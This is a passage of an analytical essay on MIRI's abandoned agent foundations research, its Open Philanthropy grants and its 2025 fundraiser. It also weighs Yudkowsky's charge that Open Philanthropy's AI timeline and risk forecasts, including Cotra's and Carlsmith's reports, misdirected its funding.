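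Readers of the announcement asked for a post-mortem on the research. One of them also thought it odd for MIRI to drop slow basic research while campaigning for a halt to AI development, since the point of a halt is to gain time and such research is an obvious use for it. Someone replying from MIRI's side said that MIRI still paid for some safety research and was open to more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves. The same person thought the world was better off with agent foundations research than without it.

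### What a donor asked in 2025

In December 2025, MIRI opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). In the online discussion, a reader asked MIRI to list what it had produced and spent in recent years. The reader suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could at least give their rough type, the hours spent on them, and any effects they had.

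A MIRI employee answered that the main reason such lists didn't exist was not secrecy but that MIRI wanted the freedom to try odd projects with a small chance of success, without justifying each at length. The employee added that some donors were happy to pay for that, and that those who wanted a specific, measurable product should give less to MIRI.

The reader was not satisfied. Many charities change direction often and still tell donors which projects succeeded, how they know, what the projects cost, and what the results suggest about the next one. Even a funder who likes to back projects that are unlikely to succeed needs some way to choose between the organisations proposing them.

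The employee then judged several of MIRI's efforts, stressing that these were personal opinions and not MIRI's position. The employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because it produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee also considered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestseller that Soares and Yudkowsky published in 2025, a slam dunk. A big research push in "2020/2021" was, in the employee's view, the right bet but led to "(essentially) nothing".

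That date does not match MIRI's documents, in which MIRI describes one large, ambitious research effort that failed. The effort began in 2017, and by December 2020 MIRI had stopped treating it as its main hope. MIRI describes 2021 and 2022 mostly as a time of searching for new plans. The employee probably meant the same programme and dated it by when it ended, but may have meant a later attempt that MIRI never described. An outsider can't even be sure which project the verdict is about, which rather supports the reader's complaint.

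Some of these verdicts are easier to check than others. Anyone can read the agent foundations papers and look for their influence on other researchers, though the employee gave no examples. In 2018 Soares wrote that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to, since its value lay in having made its authors less confused. Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether starting the private programme was a reasonable decision, because that depends on what its staff had reason to believe at the time.

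The employee also thought that MIRI's estimates of a project's chances had been "pretty calibrated". This claim would help a donor most, and MIRI could support it by publishing the estimates with their dates and results, as Open Philanthropy did with its forecasts in 2022. Soares did this on a small scale with his forecasts about the 2016 reviews, which were not especially accurate.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser reached 57% of its target, with $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money. Soon afterwards, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz is the main source of money for Open Philanthropy, which had doubted MIRI's research, but his gift is weak evidence of a more favourable view of that research. By then MIRI was raising money chiefly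 to warn the public and to help governments draft an agreement, and it said it was still doing only a small amount of technical research on AI safety.

### How far MIRI came to agree with its funder

MIRI's later statements agree most closely with the 2016 review on timing. Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought agent foundations especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence in nine years, which was within that period. MIRI had also concluded from the latest language models that developers might need few or no further ideas to build it. A few months later, MIRI gave up on the agent foundations team because it thought too little time remained.

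MIRI and Open Philanthropy never agreed about the alternatives to MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had compared MIRI's programme with other research it could fund and found it less promising. MIRI said in 2020 that losing confidence in its own projects had not made it more hopeful about other people's, and in 2024 it thought that most of the field was avoiding the main difficulty. Hypothetically, if MIRI had cut its estimate of its own approach's chance of making advanced AI safe from 20% to 2%, and its estimate for the popular approaches from 5% to 1%, it would still think Open Philanthropy had ranked the options the wrong way round. Critics who quote MIRI's words "largely failed" as proof that the money should have gone to machine learning research are therefore drawing a conclusion that MIRI rejects.

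MIRI did not accept the criticism of its papers either. Soares had conceded particular flaws in 2016, but MIRI still called the team's work stellar when it let the team go. Open Philanthropy had softened its criticism after the review of logical induction. The comparison with an unsupervised graduate student applied to the results Open Philanthropy's advisers read in 2016, not to everything MIRI did with the $14.6 million.

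The two sides also had different reasons for doubting that the theory would be useful. Dewey thought an exact account of ideal reasoning might never fit a real machine, however long people worked on it. MIRI's leaders mostly said that the work was too slow. If governments halted the development of advanced AI for several decades, as MIRI now wants, MIRI's main reason for abandoning agent foundations would disappear, but Dewey's objection would be as strong as before.

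## Whether Open Philanthropy's forecasts misdirected its grants

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher in 2016, argued in December 2025 that Open Philanthropy had expected advanced AI too late and rated the chance of disaster too low (*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky, 2025). He thought this was a more basic mistake than underrating MIRI's papers. He believed these forecasts had controlled its funding, and that it had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He had been telling people this privately and wanted anyone with contrary evidence to correct him.

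He asked for evidence from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wanted to know whether anyone who expected advanced AI within 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had real power over a substantial amount of money, or whether Open Philanthropy had ever put its reputation behind such views. Evidence that staff could disagree with one another, give talks or write forum posts would not impress him.

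Yudkowsky had a stake in the answer, since MIRI had received about $14.6 million from Open Philanthropy and might have hoped for more. He recalled its staff telling him in person that two reports, by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, represented the outlook that would decide MIRI's chances of a grant.

### The two reports

Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report in 2020 on when someone could afford to train transformative AI. She estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods, how quickly better methods would reduce that amount, and how fast computing budgets would grow. She used biology to estimate the initial amount. Her lowest starting point was based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and her highest on all the computation in animal brains over evolution. Her middle estimates for these two were about 10^28 and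 10^41 operations, a ten-trillion-fold difference.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. It predicted that Cotra's report would affect millions of dollars in funding.

The forecast in Cotra's report depends heavily on the inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who admired the report, put his own numbers into her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky suspected that people were choosing inputs to match a date they already had in mind. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his mind, though he agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions. Two careful users can get dates as far apart as 2030 and 2052, so the method is useful for finding out where they disagree, but it gives a funder little reason to feel sure of either date.

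In a 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5% by dividing the catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Yudkowsky calls this method the "Multiple Stage Fallacy" because small underestimates at each step compound into a large one. With invented numbers, six steps at 60% each give about 5%, while six steps at 80% each give 26%. The arithmetic is sound if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened and if no other route leads to the same disaster, but both conditions are easy to get wrong.

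### What Karnofsky had said in 2016

Both reports came out years after the first grants, but Open Philanthropy had published a forecast in May 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Karnofsky was moderately confident in that figure and highly confident that the chance was at least 1%.

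Karnofsky had looked at surveys of AI researchers and trends in computing power, which Muehlhauser had reviewed for Open Philanthropy that spring, but found them of limited use. He relied more on long conversations with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, whom he described as close friends and an unrepresentative sample. They had been listing the abilities AI still lacked, and the list did not look especially long. Karnofsky concluded that deep learning might be enough, with perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar importance, and that part of his forecast has held up very well.

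Karnofsky gave a minimum and no median, so his 2016 statement doesn't show whether he expected AI in 25 years or 60. He clarified his views after Yudkowsky's post. Yudkowsky had also raised the question on the forum LessWrong, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One reply came from the person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky. He pointed to forecasts he had published in 2021 and said they broadly matched his views for several years before that.

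| Forecast of transformative AI | At least a 10% chance by | A 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | 2036 | Not given |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2031 | 2052 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | 2036 | 2060 |
| Karnofsky, replying to Yudkowsky | Not given | About 2031 |

Yudkowsky had recalled that when Open Philanthropy's leaders disagreed with Cotra, they generally expected AI later than she did. Karnofsky's median forecast supports this, as it was eight years later than hers. Karnofsky accepted that his old forecasts might count as bad, depending on how far anyone could have foreseen what changed his mind.

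Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on timing than on the chance of disaster. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky, who was in charge of the money, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He has since confirmed that this was his view for most of the period. The range is extremely wide, but even its lower end is twice Carlsmith's 5%.

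### The replies from Oxford

Yudkowsky had included "Oxford EA", the effective altruists around the university, in his charge, and several of them answered. In 2017, Toby Ord had asked eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute to draw curves showing when they expected artificial general intelligence. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle estimate was therefore 2034, 17 years away. Ord's own median was 2034, and nobody saw the others' curves during the exercise.

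This is good evidence, because the participants wrote their answers down at the time, and it largely refutes the claim about timelines at Oxford. It is weaker evidence against the claim about disaster, since Ord's published estimate of the risk from AI was 10%, exactly Yudkowsky's threshold. But the institute received grants from Open Philanthropy and had no say in who got them, so the curves can't show what guided the funder.

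William MacAskill, another founder of the movement, remembered that in 2017 many people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years. He admitted that his own expectations had been wrong. Advisers with such views may have influenced grants, but MacAskill did not name any grant that they had changed.

Owen Cotton-Barratt defended the two reports as honest attempts to work out the truth in public, where others could criticise them. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff had been earnest, but thought they had still reached conclusions that suited their funders and friends because they did not realise how hard this was to avoid. Cotton-Barratt's defence is a reasonable answer to the complaint about promotion, since publishing 169 pages of assumptions invites disagreement. But Open Philanthropy's leaders also used the work to persuade people. Marginal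 Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022) reproduced an email in which Karnofsky was still using Cotra's analysis to argue that people should take the prospect of transformative AI seriously.

Matthew Barnett objected that Cotra had forecast transformative AI, not artificial general intelligence. She defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Barnett still thinks a median of about 2050 is reasonable for that, and personally estimates 2045. The distinction matters when comparing Cotra's date with Ord's, because AI could match people at most intellectual work some years before it had such an effect on growth. It is a weaker defense of Karnofsky's forecast, because his more detailed 2016 definition also included AI that could do most of that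 year's full-time jobs at about the cost of a human worker, whatever happened to growth.

None of these four replies shows who controlled the money. Ord and MacAskill described what people believed, Cotton-Barratt explained why the funder published its reports, and Barnett disputed whether the forecast was wrong.

### Did the forecasts control the money?

Two replies on LessWrong addressed the grants. A commenter who posts as Buck thought Open Philanthropy had aimed most of its AI safety spending at cases where AI arrived within 30 years or the risk from it was above 10%, because staff thought they could do more good there. Karnofsky said that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time on what Open Philanthropy should do if AI was only ten, five or three years away.

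Some argue that a funder may sensibly prepare for an outcome it considers unlikely. A contributor to the forum discussion *Broad Timelines* favors concentrating on an early arrival of AI because it is probably more dangerous, fewer people are ready for it, and it is easier to plan for, since less will have changed by then.

In a hypothetical example, one grant does 10 units of good if AI arrives within 20 years and none otherwise, while another does 1 unit of good only if AI arrives later. A funder that gives early arrival a 10% chance should expect 1 unit from the first grant and 0.9 from the second. At 50%, it should expect 5 units and 0.5. The first grant is the better choice in both cases, but the higher forecast makes preparing for early AI five times as valuable. A funder that also pays for malaria nets and farm animal campaigns might then move a lot more money into AI.

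Karnofsky's 2016 writing suggests that the forecasts could have misdirected grants. He wrote that without the estimated 10% chance of early AI, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area but would not have had such a high priority. This is the best published evidence that the forecast influenced spending, and Buck cited it. If a 10% chance justified a higher priority, a 50% chance should have justified an even higher one. Karnofsky doubts that more money would have helped. He thinks many people who expected AI very soon wanted him to spend as fast as possible and neglect policy, and that following their advice would often have led to worse results.

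Buck and Karnofsky also answered a slightly different question from Yudkowsky's. He wanted to know whether people who thought early AI or disaster likely had decided where money went, and they described the situations the grants were meant for. Karnofsky's range for the chance of a takeover partly answers his question. On timelines, the replies contain only recollections and give no example of a grant that somebody with a shorter forecast had pushed through. Open Philanthropy could settle much of this by publishing the dated forecasts of the people who approved its largest AI grants.

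Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He had compared Open Philanthropy to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who tells the passengers there is a 10% chance of serious flooding within a week while somebody else tries to get them into the lifeboats. He told Buck that if the man also urged people to prepare for an early sinking, whether this excused him depended on what would have happened without him. Buck thought the comparison failed because the man was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink quickly. Yudkowsky also argued that researchers who took money from a funder with Open Philanthropy's outlook tended to write papers that did more harm than good, but he offered little evidence.

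The evidence on whether Open Philanthropy promoted short timelines is mixed. One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, for fear of encouraging others to build AI. If so, some insiders thought early AI was more likely than the public was told. Open Philanthropy did publish a report by Tom Davidson that pointed to shorter timelines, but only two months after ChatGPT came out. Someone who had worked on the report's software said that its basic model existed by December 2021, which makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy had simply followed the change in public opinion.

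Open Philanthropy expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did. According to another participant, Cotra's report predicted that a company would spend $1 billion on training a single AI system in 2025. In 2022 a group of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, expected the most spent on a single system to be $35 million in 2024 and $300 million in 2050.

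Yudkowsky's own record is hard to score because he mostly avoided giving dates. In 2017 he bet at even odds, not entirely seriously, that AI would end the world by 2030. A critic in the discussion inferred from this and a later remark that Yudkowsky's median was between 2028 and 2030. The critic calculated that Cotra's forecast would prove better than Yudkowsky's if AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy came after about 2037. Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than giving a detailed wrong answer. This is a fair criticism of Cotra, but a funder still has to decide how much to spend.

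### What a better forecast could have changed before 2018

Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports came too late to influence the first grants. They also came after all four of Open Philanthropy's general grants to MIRI, the last in February 2020, so they could at most have discouraged a fifth. But the beliefs behind the reports may be older, as Karnofsky's account of his own views suggests, and could still have misdirected the early grants.

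A forecast could have changed little about the FLI grants. Open Philanthropy contributed in 2015, before Karnofsky had published any figure, and its money already covered every proposal the panel thought strongest. If it had expected advanced AI by the mid-2030s, it might have pressed FLI to seek out more work on deep learning, but that would have meant changing a competition funded mostly by Musk.

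The effect on MIRI could have been larger. By the reasoning of Open Philanthropy's advisers, a shorter forecast was a reason to give MIRI's mathematics less money, which Yudkowsky probably would not have liked. The advisers had thought the mathematics especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it had a 2% chance of helping in that case and a 20% chance otherwise. A funder that gave that case a 10% chance would put the mathematics' overall chance of helping at about 18%. At 50%, the overall chance falls to 11%.

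A more pessimistic view of the risk would have favoured MIRI, since it makes unusual approaches more worth trying. Open Philanthropy took some account of this. It noted that MIRI seemed to assign "an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents" and to doubt that general safety measures would be easy. It listed this as a reason for the 2016 grant because it wanted some people in the field to look for ways standard methods could fail. Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore helped MIRI get the money, even if nobody at the funder shared it. Open Philanthropy's published reasons for not giving more were mainly about the quality and relevance of the research.

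### The reviewers' condition after ten years

The advisers' 20-year period runs until 2036, so it is now about half over. Their condition was both that transformative AI would come from deep learning and that it would arrive within that period.

The part about deep learning looks right. The leading AI systems of late 2026 all come from it, and no rival approach is close.

It is less certain whether transformative AI will arrive by the 2036 deadline. It has not arrived by Cotra's standard, since the world economy is growing far more slowly than 20% a year. But Karnofsky now thinks it will more likely than not arrive by about 2031. *Broad Timelines* gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research in less than five years. That would nearly meet one of Karnofsky's 2016 criteria, which is AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a world-changing technology. Barnett's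 estimate of 2045 is nine years after the deadline, but it uses the stricter standard based on economic growth.

The evidence so far favours Open Philanthropy's reviewers over MIRI on which research to fund, and Yudkowsky over Open Philanthropy on timing. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, the reviewers will have been right to worry about that possibility, and Karnofsky's median forecast of 2060 will have been more than 20 years too late. Neither result would show that a better forecast would have led to better grants.

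If the deadline passes without transformative AI, MIRI's mathematical research would in principle have had the extra time it needed. But MIRI no longer has its agent foundations team, so other researchers would have to do the work.
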